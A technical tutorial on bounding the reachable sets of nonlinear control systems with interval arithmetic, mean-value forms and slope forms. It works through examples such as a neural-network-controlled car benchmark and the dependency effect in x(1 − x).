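# Interval, Mean-Value and Taylor Bounds on the Reachable Sets of Nonlinear Systems, and Their Use in Verifying Autonomous Controllers

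## Reachable sets and what a bound on them proves

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a dynamical system can reach from its possible starting states under its possible inputs. Engineers use it to prove that a vehicle, an aircraft or an insulin pump cannot enter a specified dangerous state. The idea began in computer science in the early 1980s, when researchers started to prove properties of digital systems automatically by checking every state a system could reach. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) write in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that researchers extended the idea to continuous quantities, such as position and speed, in the 1990s, and that the first tools able to handle nontrivial continuous motion appeared in the early 2000s. They add that industry relies mostly on simulation and testing.

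A car, unlike a digital circuit, has infinitely many states, so they can't be checked one by one. For most nonlinear systems (those whose equations contain products of variables, sines and the like), nobody can calculate the reachable states exactly, so practical methods calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain them all. Interval arithmetic does this by calculating with ranges instead of numbers, mean-value forms use bounds on derivatives, and Taylor models use polynomials with a bound on their error. The methods differ in how much larger the calculated set is than the true one, and most of the difficulty of the subject is in keeping that excess small.

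### A car, its disturbance and its controller

The usual model is a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(x, u, w).

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The controller chooses the control u. The disturbance w is whatever else acts on the system, including model errors that the analyst can bound but not remove. The known function f gives the rate at which each coordinate of the state changes.

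Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly competition among verification tools, describe a simple car of this kind. Its state has four coordinates: the position (x₁, x₂), the heading x₃ in radians and the speed x₄. They obey

dx₁/dt = x₄ cos x₃,  dx₂/dt = x₄ sin x₃,  dx₃/dt = u₂,  dx₄/dt = u₁ + w.

The controller sets the acceleration u₁ and the turning rate u₂. The disturbance w can take any value between −0.0001 and 0.0001. If uncorrected, it would change the speed by at most 0.001 over ten seconds. The car starts somewhere in a box, a product of intervals, one for each coordinate: x₁ in [9.5, 9.55], x₂ in [−4.5, −4.45], x₃ in [2.1, 2.11] and x₄ in [1.5, 1.51]. It starts about 10.5 units from the origin, moving up and to the left. Within ten seconds it has to arrive close to the origin, nearly stopped and pointing along the first axis.

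A neural network does the steering. Such a network is a function built in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector and passes every resulting number through a fixed curve φ. With one hidden layer the whole controller is

N(x) = W₁ φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁,

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. Common choices of φ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, require only that the slope of φ stay between 0 and 1, a condition that the usual curves meet, if necessary after rescaling. The car's network takes in four numbers, has 500 neurons in its hidden layer and puts out two, so training had to fix 3,502 weights and offsets. It is a long formula, but still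 a formula, and one can in principle bound it like any other.

Substituting the network for u gives the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w), in which the controller responds at every instant. A digital controller cannot do that. The car's network reads the state every 0.2 seconds and holds its command constant until the next reading, an arrangement that engineers call sample-and-hold or zero-order hold:

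dx/dt = f(x(t), N(x(0.2k)), w(t))  for t from 0.2k to 0.2(k + 1).

The controller therefore issues fifty commands in ten seconds of driving, and between readings the car follows a command based on an earlier state. Proving a property of one of these two closed loops does not prove it for the other.

### Two checks on an enclosure

Once the starting state x₀ and the whole history of the disturbance are fixed, the equation has a single solution. Write ξ(t; x₀, w) for the state it arrives at by time t. With X₀ for the set of allowed starting states and W for the set of allowed disturbance values, the reachable set at time t is

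R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, and w(s) in W for every s from 0 to t }.

This definition allows the disturbance to change from moment to moment. JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, treated the car's disturbance w as an unknown constant, so its result covers fewer disturbance histories than the definition requires.

An enclosure of R(t), written R̄(t), is a computed set guaranteed to contain R(t); many authors call it an overapproximation. Its conservatism is the amount by which it exceeds the true set. Stating what the analyst wants to know about the system also requires an unsafe set S of states to avoid, a goal set G of states to end up in, and a horizon T, the time at which the analysis stops.

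The car has a goal but no obstacle. A second benchmark in the same competition adds one, using a robot with almost the same equations and no disturbance. The robot starts at rest, with each position coordinate between 2.9 and 3.1, and after six seconds both coordinates must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The obstacle is the square from 1 to 2 in each coordinate, at any heading and any speed, and it sits squarely on the straight line from start to goal. Jafarpour and colleagues call a task of this form a target-avoid problem, and they settle it with two checks on the enclosure:

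- avoid: R̄(t) and S have no point in common, for every t from 0 to T;
- reach: R̄(T) lies entirely inside G.

Both checks cover infinitely many trajectories, and both work because the enclosure contains the true reachable set. If the enclosure misses the obstacle, so does the true set, and if the enclosure fits in the goal, so does the true set.

Safety must hold for every t, including the times between controller readings. A robot moving at speed 1 covers 0.2 units between two readings, enough to clip the corner of the obstacle and be clear of it by the next reading. A sound tool therefore encloses all the states over each short stretch of time, as well as those at its end. The reach check concerns only one instant, and the set for a whole stretch may extend outside the goal even if every state is inside it at that instant. In simulations the competition's car enters its goal only at the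 last moment, and JuliaReach got a more precise result by evaluating its enclosure at exactly t = 10 instead of over the final stretch.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give practical reasons for stopping at a finite time horizon: failures often show up within a known time if they show up at all, a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid forever, and the unbounded problem is often harder. However, a proof for the first ten seconds does not cover any later time. It is also a proof about the equations, and does not show how well they match the machine.

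### Verified, falsified and unknown

If a check succeeds, the tool reports the property as verified. When R̄(t) overlaps the unsafe set, the check fails, but the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach. The tool should then report "unknown", because the overlap shows only that the system "may enter the unsafe region", in the wording of *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023).

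Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, bound the values of x² − x for x between 2 and 3, where the true range is [2, 6]. The mean-value form encloses this range in [1.25, 6.25]. They also compute an inner approximation, a set containing only values the function provably attains, and get [2.25, 5.25]. Suppose values above some limit are unsafe. If the limit is 7, the enclosure proves that the function is safe. If the limit is 5, the inner approximation proves that a violation occurs. The function is also safe for a limit of 6.1 and unsafe for a limit of 5.5, but the two computed sets are not enough to prove either.

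A "falsified" verdict therefore needs separate evidence, because an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe set does not prove a violation. Inner approximations can provide that evidence, though Goubault and Putot describe them as little explored. More often, a tool looks for a single run that violates the specification. CORA, another entrant in the competition, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary numerical simulation introduces errors.

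A bound is useful only if it is not too conservative. The set of all possible states encloses every reachable set, but it proves nothing. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a less extreme example with two settings of an automated insulin pump. For one setting, the enclosure proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the same analysis cannot prove this, which leaves open whether that setting is worse or the enclosure is too loose. Results for the same system can also differ between tools. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" for a double-pendulum controller that JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach verified.

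An analyst who gets an "unknown" result can try again with a tighter enclosure. According to Althoff and colleagues, the error depends on the time step and the size of the initial set, and both can in principle be made arbitrarily small, if necessary by splitting the initial set and bounding each piece separately. Platzer and Clarke (2007), in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, use a loop that halves the tolerance after every failure. It stops when the proof succeeds or when the tolerance is so small that a sensible engineer would want more margin than the system has. In the second case, it reports the system as unsafe with a stated "fragility". However, splitting can require a lot of computation. JuliaReach needed 21 pieces for the car, even though it cut only two of the four coordinates. Halving every coordinate once produces 16 pieces for a four-dimensional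 system and 4,096 for a twelve-dimensional one.

### Why not compute the set exactly?

Reachability is hard to determine for nonlinear systems partly because it is undecidable for many classes of system, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in finite time for every member of the class. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that nonlinear motion is enough to make reachability undecidable, even without switching between modes of operation. They report that switching is also enough when there are three or more variables, even if the system moves at a constant velocity within each region of its state space.

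*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes reachability decidable for some classes of systems that mix continuous motion with switching, but that reachability stays undecidable for other, fairly simple classes. Particular cases in those classes may still be solvable, but a tool that always stops and never errs must sometimes return "unknown" on them.

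Hamilton–Jacobi methods approximate the exact reachable set by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid that divides the state space into cells. With 100 divisions per coordinate, the car would need 10⁸ cells and a twelve-dimensional aircraft 10²⁴. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) contrasts this exponential growth with set propagation, many forms of which require computation that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Set propagation encloses the states reached from the initial set over one short time step, then repeats from the enclosure at the end of that step. Errors can build up over these steps. The sets must also have shapes that a computer can store in little memory, and *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that convex shapes add conservatism when the true set is bent or irregular.

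### Why not simulate more?

Simulation has no conservatism, since every state it finds is reachable up to numerical error, but it can miss reachable states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with three state variables and four modes, and only 6 entered one particular mode. At that rate, a test campaign of 500 runs would miss the mode about 55% of the time. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

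Platzer and Clarke proved that a purely numerical procedure cannot establish safety with any finite number of runs, however well chosen, even for a single step of continuous motion. Suppose a procedure evaluates the motion at finitely many points and then returns "safe". Some other smooth motion agrees with the first at all of those points but enters the unsafe set between two of them. The procedure gets the same values for both motions, so it wrongly returns "safe" for the second. Evaluating derivatives at the points as well does not help, because the second motion can match those too. Platzer and Clarke also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, numerical methods can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as one likes, which is useful but is not a proof of safety.

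A bound on the derivative makes the proof valid if it holds everywhere, including between the simulated points. If the outcome changes by at most 2 units per unit change in the starting state, and every allowed start lies within 0.01 of a simulated one, then every outcome lies within 0.02 of a simulated outcome. Methods that build guaranteed enclosures around simulated runs, such as those in Fan (2016), *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures*, need this kind of information about behavior away from the runs.

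For a function with several inputs and outputs, the derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each row belongs to one output and each column to one input, and the entry where they meet is the rate at which that output changes with that input. In the car's equations the first output is the horizontal velocity x₄ cos x₃. Its row of the Jacobian, taken over the four state coordinates, is

(0, 0, −x₄ sin x₃, cos x₃),

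which at a heading of 2.1 and a speed of 1.5 comes to about (0, 0, −1.295, −0.505). Turning the car by a further 0.01 radians therefore changes its horizontal velocity by about −0.013. These numbers hold at one state only. A proof needs a range for each entry that is valid over a whole box of states.

A Taylor polynomial uses higher derivatives as well. It approximates a function near a chosen point by a polynomial whose value and first few derivatives agree with the function's there. Around a heading of 2.1, with h for the deviation from it, the second-degree polynomial for cos x₃ is roughly

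−0.505 − 0.863h + 0.252h².

The error depends on the third derivative, which for the cosine never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Apart from the rounding of the printed coefficients, the error is therefore at most |h|³/6, or about 0.00000017 for any heading within 0.01 of 2.1. A person can find such a bound for the cosine by hand, but a computer has to find it for a controller with 500 neurons, by calculating with ranges.

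## Interval arithmetic and the dependency effect

Interval arithmetic replaces each uncertain number in a calculation with an interval that contains it, and its rules guarantee that the resulting interval contains every value the calculation could have produced. Ramon Moore had the idea in 1958 while working for Lockheed. According to colleagues in the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), his first general-purpose interval program solved differential equations, and his book *Interval Analysis* (1966) drew other researchers into the subject. One colleague adds that several people in Russia had invented similar methods from the 1920s on, but their work did not start a field.

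### The rules of calculation

Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the rules from elementary inequalities. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c];
- xy lies in [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)];
- x/y lies in [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0.

Subtraction pairs opposite ends because x − y is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest. Multiplication needs all four endpoint products because which one is smallest depends on the signs. Each rule gives the exact range when x and y can vary independently.

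Functions of one variable are also easy to bound. The exponential function never decreases, so it maps [a, b] to [eᵃ, eᵇ], and the same reasoning covers ReLU and tanh. Sine and cosine rise and fall, so *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) compares their values at the two ends with those at any peak or trough in between. On [1, 2] the sine is 0.841 at one end and 0.909 at the other, but it peaks at π/2, about 1.571, so its range is [0.841, 1]. The square also needs its own rule, because it falls and then rises. Squaring [−1, 1] gives [0, 1], whereas multiplying [−1, 1] by [−1, 1] gives [−1, 1], because the product rule allows the two factors to differ.

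A computer can use these rules to bound the motion of the competition's car. The car's horizontal velocity is x₄ cos x₃, where the heading x₃ starts in [2.1, 2.11] and the speed x₄ starts in [1.5, 1.51]. The cosine decreases over that range of headings, so it lies in [−0.5135, −0.5048]. Multiplying by the speed gives [−0.7754, −0.7572], so the car initially moves left at 0.757 to 0.776 units per second from every allowed starting state.

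### Inclusion functions

An inclusion function for f is a rule F that takes a box X and returns a box containing f(x) for every x in X. The definition requires nothing about tightness. A rule that returned [−1, 1] for every input would be a valid inclusion function for the sine. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore distinguish three further properties:

- F is monotone if a smaller box never gives a result that sticks out of the larger box's result: whenever X lies in Y, F(X) lies in F(Y);
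- F is thin if it returns exactly f(x) when the box shrinks to the single point x;
- F is minimal if F(X) is always the smallest box that contains all the values of f on X.

Ideally, an analyst would use the minimal inclusion function, which Jafarpour and colleagues prove is at least as tight as a bound based on the greatest rate of change of the function being bounded. But computing the minimal inclusion function requires finding the true minimum and maximum of every output over the box, which is intractable for most functions of interest.

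The practical alternative is to build an inclusion function from those of simple operations. Suppose f(x) = g(h(x)), and G and H are inclusion functions for g and h. For any x in X, h(x) lies in H(X). Since G(H(X)) contains the value of g at every point of H(X), it contains g(h(x)), which is f(x). So G(H(X)) is an inclusion function for f. If G and H are monotone, so is their composition, because enlarging X can only enlarge H(X), which can only enlarge G(H(X)).

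Replacing every operation in a formula, however long, with its interval version gives the natural inclusion function, or natural form. The car's controller is such a formula, so it has a natural form, which a program can evaluate about as easily as the network itself. A natural form is thin if all its interval operations are thin, but it may not be minimal even if they are all minimal.

### What happens when a variable occurs twice

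For x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule bounds x − x by [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although the true value is always 0. This widening, called the dependency effect, occurs because the rule lets the two occurrences of x vary independently, so the result also covers differences such as 1 − 0.

The product x(1 − x) shows where the extra values come from. On [0, 1] the factor 1 − x also has the range [0, 1], so the natural form gives [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1], while the true range is [0, 0.25]. The possible pairs (x, 1 − x) form a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A box cannot represent the segment, so the calculation replaces it with the unit square. The corner (1, 1) of that square produces the upper bound of 1, although no x makes both factors equal to 1.

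Completing the square rewrites the function as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x occurs only once. Now x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2], its square lies in [0, 1/4], and so does the result, which is the exact range. More generally, the natural form of a continuous function gives the exact range whenever each variable occurs once and each operation has an exact rule. The operands at every step then depend on different variables, so they can take their values in any combination, as the rules assume.

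Variables repeat in feedback systems because the state enters the equations both directly and through the controller. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives the example of a program that repeatedly replaces h with a(h)·h + u. The factor a(h) falls as h rises, which damps errors. Near the resting value h = 1, the factor is 0.9, and its fall contributes −0.27 to the derivative of the product, so one step multiplies a small error by 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63. The natural form bounds a(h) and h separately, so it adds the sizes of the two effects and multiplies the radius of the interval by 0.9 + 0.27 = 1.17. The computed bound therefore grows at each step even though the true error shrinks.

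### Why no rewriting rule removes the effect

The bounds given by a natural inclusion function depend on how the function is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare two formulas for the same function on [−1, 1]. The natural form gives [0, 4], the exact range, for (x + 1)², but [−1, 4] for x² + 2x + 1. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) notes that Horner's scheme, which nests a polynomial's terms to save multiplications, often gives tighter enclosures. In this example, however, the nested formula x(x + 2) + 1 gives [−2, 4], which is wider than either of the others.

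Rewriting by hand can help a great deal. Neumaier (2015), in *Improving interval enclosures*, reports the results of a challenge he had set to specialists in 2008. The task was to bound one coordinate of a three-dimensional vector after a rotation,

[a(w² + x² − y² − z²) + 2b(xy − wz) + 2c(xz + wy)] / (w² + x² + y² + z²),

where a, b and c describe the vector and w, x, y and z the rotation, all within given intervals. The true range is about [−2.96, 8.01].

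| Method | Enclosure | Width as a share of the true width | Interval operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural form | [−7.49, 19.29] | 244% | 21 |
| Moore's rearrangement | [−5.81, 11.37] | 157% | 24 |
| Partial monotonicity | [−3.66, 9.23] | 117% | 60 |
| Neumaier's identities | [−3.11, 8.11] | 102% | 20.5 |

Moore wrote u for w² + x² and v for y² + z², and replaced (u − v)/(u + v) with 1 − 2/(1 + u/v), in which u and v each occur once. Partial monotonicity uses the fact that, for some variables, the result only increases or only decreases as the variable grows with the others fixed, so only the variable's end values matter. Neumaier's solution gave the tightest bounds and took slightly less computation than the natural form. It relied on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and a product formula due to Gauss that fits this particular expression, so there is little reason to expect it to work on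 other problems.

Some polynomials cannot be rewritten so that interval arithmetic gives their exact range, as Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta discuss in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. A simple example is x³ − x on [0, 1], whose minimum, −2/(3√3) ≈ −0.385, is irrational. If a formula uses only x, rational constants and the four arithmetic operations, interval arithmetic computes its bounds from the endpoints 0 and 1 and those constants. The bounds are therefore rational, so no such formula can give the exact minimum.

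Lorkowski shows that finding the range of an expression is easy when each variable occurs once, but NP-hard when variables may occur twice. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A fast rule that turned every formula into a short one without repeated variables would solve all of them. According to Kreinovich and Kosheleva's *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, the problem stays NP-hard even if the enclosure may be k times as wide as the true range. These results concern the worst case as the number of variables grows, so they leave plenty of room for improving a particular formula, but they mean that a general-purpose tool will be too loose on some inputs. Michalak and Kreinovich (2013) add that every known method with a practical running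 time gives different enclosures for some pairs of equivalent formulas. Two engineers who write the same model differently can therefore get different verdicts from the same tool.

### How fast the excess shrinks

The natural form becomes accurate on small boxes, and the convergence order measures how quickly. Write w(X) for the width of a box, measured along its longest side. Jafarpour and colleagues define the order of F as the largest α for which some constant β satisfies

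w(F(X)) − (true width of the range of f on X) ≤ β · w(X)^α

for every box X. The left-hand side is the excess width. At order 1, halving the box halves the bound on the excess. At order 2, which the mean-value forms of the next section achieve, halving the box divides that bound by four.

The natural form has order 1 in general. On a bounded region where no divisor comes close to zero, each ordinary smooth operation returns an interval at most a constant factor wider than its inputs. The width of the whole formula's result is therefore at most a constant times w(X), and the excess, which is part of that width, has the same bound.

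On [0.2, 0.4], the natural form of x(1 − x) gives [0.2, 0.4] · [0.6, 0.8] = [0.12, 0.32], while the true range is [0.16, 0.24]. The excess width is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. On [0.25, 0.35], which is half as wide, the natural form gives [0.1625, 0.2625] and the true range is [0.1875, 0.2275], so the excess halves to 0.06.

The relative error has not improved, though, because both enclosures are 2.5 times as wide as the true range. An interval a thousandth as wide around 0.3 would give the same ratio. The ratio is much worse near the top of the curve. On [0.45, 0.55], the true range is [0.2475, 0.25] and the natural form gives [0.2025, 0.3025], which is 40 times as wide. The function is almost flat there because the rise in x cancels the fall in 1 − x, and the natural form does not account for that cancellation.

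### Splitting the box

Splitting a large box can give a tighter enclosure because small boxes have a small excess. The union of the pieces' results is a valid enclosure because every x lies in at least one piece. If F is monotone, each piece's result lies inside the bound on the whole box, so the union is never worse than that bound. Moore notes that for any formula built from the four arithmetic operations, splitting can make the bounds as sharp as desired if the computer carries enough digits.

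Cutting [0, 1] into n equal pieces, with n even, gives x(1 − x) an upper bound of 1/4 + 1/(2n). Two pieces give 0.5, ten give 0.3 and a hundred give 0.255. Each further decimal digit of accuracy therefore takes ten times as many pieces. With d variables, cutting every coordinate into n pieces produces nᵈ boxes.

An example from Jafarpour and colleagues shows both the gain and the price. Their function has two inputs and two outputs,

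g(x₁, x₂) = ( (x₁ + x₂)², 4 sin((x₁ − x₂)/4) ),

and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. They bound it once as written and once after expanding the square and the sine. As written, each variable occurs once in each output, and the natural form returns the smallest possible box, about [0, 4] × [−1.92, 1.92]. The expanded formula gives about [−2, 4] × [−1.98, 1.98]. The authors then cut the input square into 1,024 equal pieces, 32 along each side, and repeat both calculations. With the expanded formula, the lower bound on the first output rises from −2 to about −0.24, close to the true value of 0.

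Splitting also helps the better formula, but for a different reason. The true set of output pairs has curved sides and fills only about a third of the smallest box around it, so without splitting, even a minimal inclusion function returns a set about three times as large as the true one. A union of 1,024 small boxes can fit the curved sides more closely than a single box.

A computer can do 1,024 evaluations for two inputs almost instantly, but dividing each of the car's coordinates into 32 pieces would produce about a million boxes. Reachability tools must also bound the equations again at every time step, so splitting is practical only for the few coordinates that matter most.

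Rewriting a formula can make splitting unnecessary. Neumaier considers the reciprocal of a product of n factors 1 − xᵢ + xᵢ², with every xᵢ in [0, 1]. The natural form bounds each factor by [0, 2], although its true range is [0.75, 1]. The bound on the product then includes zero, so the division fails until the program has split the box. Writing each factor as 0.75 + (xᵢ − 0.5)² gives its exact range without splitting. Neumaier notes that this small change saves an exponential amount of work for a program that finds the function's minimum by splitting.

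### Rounding outward

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes 0.333, and three times that is 0.999 instead of 1. An interval program that rounds both endpoints to the nearest available number could return an interval that excludes the correct answer.

The remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. One third becomes [0.333, 0.334], and three times this interval is [0.999, 1.002], which contains 1. Each rounded operation is no longer thin or minimal, but it is still an inclusion function, so the argument about composition still applies. The extra width is usually tiny, and some tools skip outward rounding, including the 2023 version of Harapanahalli and colleagues' toolbox.

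Outward rounding is easiest on a processor that can round in a chosen direction. On other processors, a program can widen each result slightly to cover the rounding error. In 1966 the University of Karlsruhe bought a computer without directed rounding. The director of its computer centre recalls in Moore's obituary that the university and the manufacturer added downward rounding to the hardware in three hours. They obtained upward rounding by negating a number, rounding it down and negating the result.

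Moore used rounded intervals to find out how many digits of a computed result were correct. One of his examples is the sequence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁, with I₀ = 1 − 1/e, or 0.63212 to five decimals. Starting from 0.63, ordinary arithmetic gives 10.8 for I₇, whose true value is about 0.112. Starting from [0.63, 0.64], interval arithmetic gives [−39.6, 10.8], which shows that no digit of the 10.8 is reliable. The dependency effect does not cause this widening, because each step uses the previous value only once. Starting values between 0.63 and 0.64 lead to results across that whole interval, so only a more accurate starting value can narrow it.

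Moore also recalls a physicist who suspected rounding error in some computer results. They reran the program with rounded intervals, which bounded the rounding error by one unit in the sixth decimal place. The actual problem was that the equations described the physical process inadequately.

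## Mean-value forms

A mean-value form reduces the dependency effect by evaluating the function at a single point, where the variables have no width, and using intervals only to bound how far the function can deviate from that value. On small boxes, the bounds are usually much tighter than those of the natural form.

The bound comes from the mean value theorem. Suppose f is a function of one variable with a continuous derivative f′, and c is a point in the interval X. For every x in X, there is a point ξ between c and x with

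f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c).

Nobody has to find ξ, because it lies somewhere in X. If an interval J(X) contains every value that f′ takes on X, then

f(x) ∈ f(c) + J(X)(X − c)  for every x in X.

The right-hand side is the mean-value form. Usually c is the midpoint of X, so X − c = [−r, r], where r is half the width of X. The form is then f(c) ± r·|J|, where |J| is the largest absolute value in J(X).

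The formula also holds for several variables and several outputs. J(X) is then a matrix of intervals that contains the Jacobian at every point of the box, and each output differs from its value at c by at most the sum of the inputs' contributions. The proof applies the one-variable theorem to each output along the straight line from c to x. The point ξ may differ between outputs, but J(X) contains the Jacobian at all of these points.

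For x(1 − x) on [0.2, 0.4], the midpoint is 0.3, the value there is 0.21, and the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The mean-value form gives

0.21 + [0.2, 0.6] · [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.15, 0.27].

The true range is [0.16, 0.24], and the natural form gave [0.12, 0.32]. The mean-value form reduces the excess width from 0.12 to 0.04 because it uses the derivative, 1 − 2x, which gives the net effect of both occurrences of x. Raising x increases the product through the factor x and decreases it through the factor 1 − x.

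This matters for feedback, where opposing effects are common. In the program that repeatedly replaces h with a(h)·h + u, the natural form widened a small interval around h = 1 at every step. The derivative there is 0.63, so on a narrow interval the mean-value form multiplies the radius by only slightly more than 0.63, and the computed bound shrinks along with the true error.

### Bounding the derivative automatically

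A program can find J(X) by automatic differentiation, which calculates a derivative alongside the value of a formula, one operation at a time. Each intermediate result is a pair (u, u′) of a value and its derivative. A constant k starts as (k, 0) and the variable as (x, 1), and the ordinary rules of calculus combine the pairs:

- (u, u′) + (v, v′) = (u + v, u′ + v′);
- (u, u′) · (v, v′) = (uv, u′v + uv′);
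- sin(u, u′) = (sin u, u′ cos u).

These rules give the derivative at one point when applied to numbers, and an enclosure of the derivative over the whole box when applied to intervals. For x(1 − x) on [0.2, 0.4], x has the pair ([0.2, 0.4], 1) and 1 − x has the pair ([0.6, 0.8], −1), so the product rule gives the derivative bound [0.6, 0.8] − [0.2, 0.4] = [0.2, 0.6]. With several variables, the second entry of each pair is a row of the Jacobian.

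*A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* (2026) uses centred forms with such pairs in a computer-assisted proof in geometry. It points out that if a program replaces a difficult function with a bound on it, the derivative of that bound may not bound the function's derivative. For example, 0.001 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, a constant whose derivative is 0, but the function's slope reaches 1.

A basic mean-value form takes only a few lines of code in *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024), a toolbox built on the numerical computing framework JAX. JAX turns a function into a program for its derivative, and immrax replaces each operation in that program with its interval version. Like the same group's 2023 toolbox, the 2024 version of immrax does not round outward, so its results are not fully rigorous.

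### Why the excess shrinks quadratically

Halving the interval around 0.3 shows how the two forms differ.

| Interval | Excess width, natural form | Excess width, mean-value form |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| [0.25, 0.35] | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| [0.275, 0.325] | 0.03 | 0.0025 |

Halving the input interval divides the mean-value form's excess width by four. Over two halvings, the mean-value form goes from 1.5 times as wide as the true range to 1.25 and then 1.125 times, while the natural form stays at 2.5 times.

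Moore introduced a centred form and showed by examples that its error behaves like the square of the interval's width. According to *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981), he conjectured that this was true in general. For one variable, the argument is short. The mean-value form has width w(X)·|J|. If J(X) does not contain zero, the function rises or falls all the way across X, at a rate no smaller than the smallest absolute value in J(X). The true range is therefore at least w(X) times that smallest rate. Subtracting gives

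excess width ≤ w(X) · w(J(X)).

The same bound holds when J(X) contains zero, because |J| is then at most w(J(X)). For an ordinary smooth formula, w(J(X)) is at most a constant times w(X), so the excess is at most a constant times w(X)².

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) proves a version for several variables, in which the bound is the sum of these products over the inputs. A program has already calculated all the widths involved, so with almost no extra computation it can report how loose its enclosure might be. On [0.2, 0.4] the bound is 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08, twice the actual excess.

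Higher orders are possible in special cases. In *On Higher Order Centered Forms*, Alefeld and Lohner (1985) obtain order n + 1 for functions of the form f(c) + (x − c)ⁿh(x), but they say the result has limited practical value because a suitable point c is seldom known and may not exist. Taylor models, covered in the next section, use higher derivatives without needing such a point.

### Wide boxes and turning points

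Quadratic convergence describes how the bounds behave on small boxes. On [0, 1], the derivative of x(1 − x) ranges over [−1, 1], and the mean-value form gives 0.25 ± 0.5 = [−0.25, 0.75]. This interval is as wide as the natural form's [0, 1] and four times as wide as the true range [0, 0.25]. Neumaier warns that on wide boxes a centred form can even be worse than plain interval arithmetic. He recommends centred forms for complicated functions whose inputs are known about as accurately as engineering measurements, typically to within a few percent.

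Turning points cause a different problem. On [0.45, 0.55], the mean-value form of x(1 − x) gives [0.245, 0.255], which is four times as wide as the true range [0.2475, 0.25]. The natural form is 40 times as wide, but shrinking the interval around 0.5 leaves the mean-value form's ratio at four, because the excess and the true range both shrink quadratically. Neumaier describes the consequence for programs that look for a function's minimum by splitting boxes and discarding those that cannot contain it. Near the minimum, the bounds are too loose to discard many boxes, so the program ends up with a cluster of small ones.

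Alefeld (1984), in *The Centered Form and the Mean Value Form*, proves that a form centred at the midpoint always overestimates the function's true range if the function takes its largest or smallest value at any point inside the interval.

The mean-value form also cannot improve on the natural form where the natural form is already exact. For the car's initial horizontal velocity, x₄ cos x₃, the natural form gives the exact range, about [−0.77532, −0.75726]. The mean-value form takes more work to calculate and gives a negligibly wider bound, [−0.77537, −0.75719].

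### Slopes instead of derivatives

The derivative bound is wider than it needs to be. It has to cover the rate of change at every point of X, although the form only compares f(x) with the value at one fixed point c. The average rate of change between those two points,

(f(x) − f(c))/(x − c),

is called a slope, and an enclosure of all the slopes can take the place of J(X).

*Expansion and Estimation of the Range of Nonlinear Functions* (Rump, 1996) uses x² on [0.5, 1.5] with c = 1 as an example. The derivative 2x lies in [1, 3], while the slope (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1 lies in [1.5, 2.5]. The derivative gives an enclosure of 1 ± 1.5 = [−0.5, 2.5], and the slope gives 1 ± 1.25 = [−0.25, 2.25]. The true range is [0.25, 2.25], so the upper bound from the slope is exact.

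A program can calculate slopes one operation at a time, much as it does derivatives. Rump adds a shortcut for convex functions, whose graphs curve upward. The slope between two points on the graph increases when either point moves right, so the extreme slopes come from the ends of the intervals. For e^(x²) on the same interval, the derivative bound is [1.284, 28.46], the usual slope bound is [1.926, 23.72], and Rump's is [2.869, 13.54]. Slopes also exist for functions with corners, such as the absolute value, which has no derivative at zero.

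An example Alefeld took from a textbook shows how much these choices can matter. The function x³ − 3x² + 3x equals 1 + (x − 1)³, so its true range on [0.9, 1.1] is [0.999, 1.001].

| Method, with c = 1 | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| Natural form | [−0.201, 2.201] |
| Mean-value form, derivative bounded as 3x² − 6x + 3 | [0.877, 1.123] |
| Slope form, slopes added term by term | [0.939, 1.061] |
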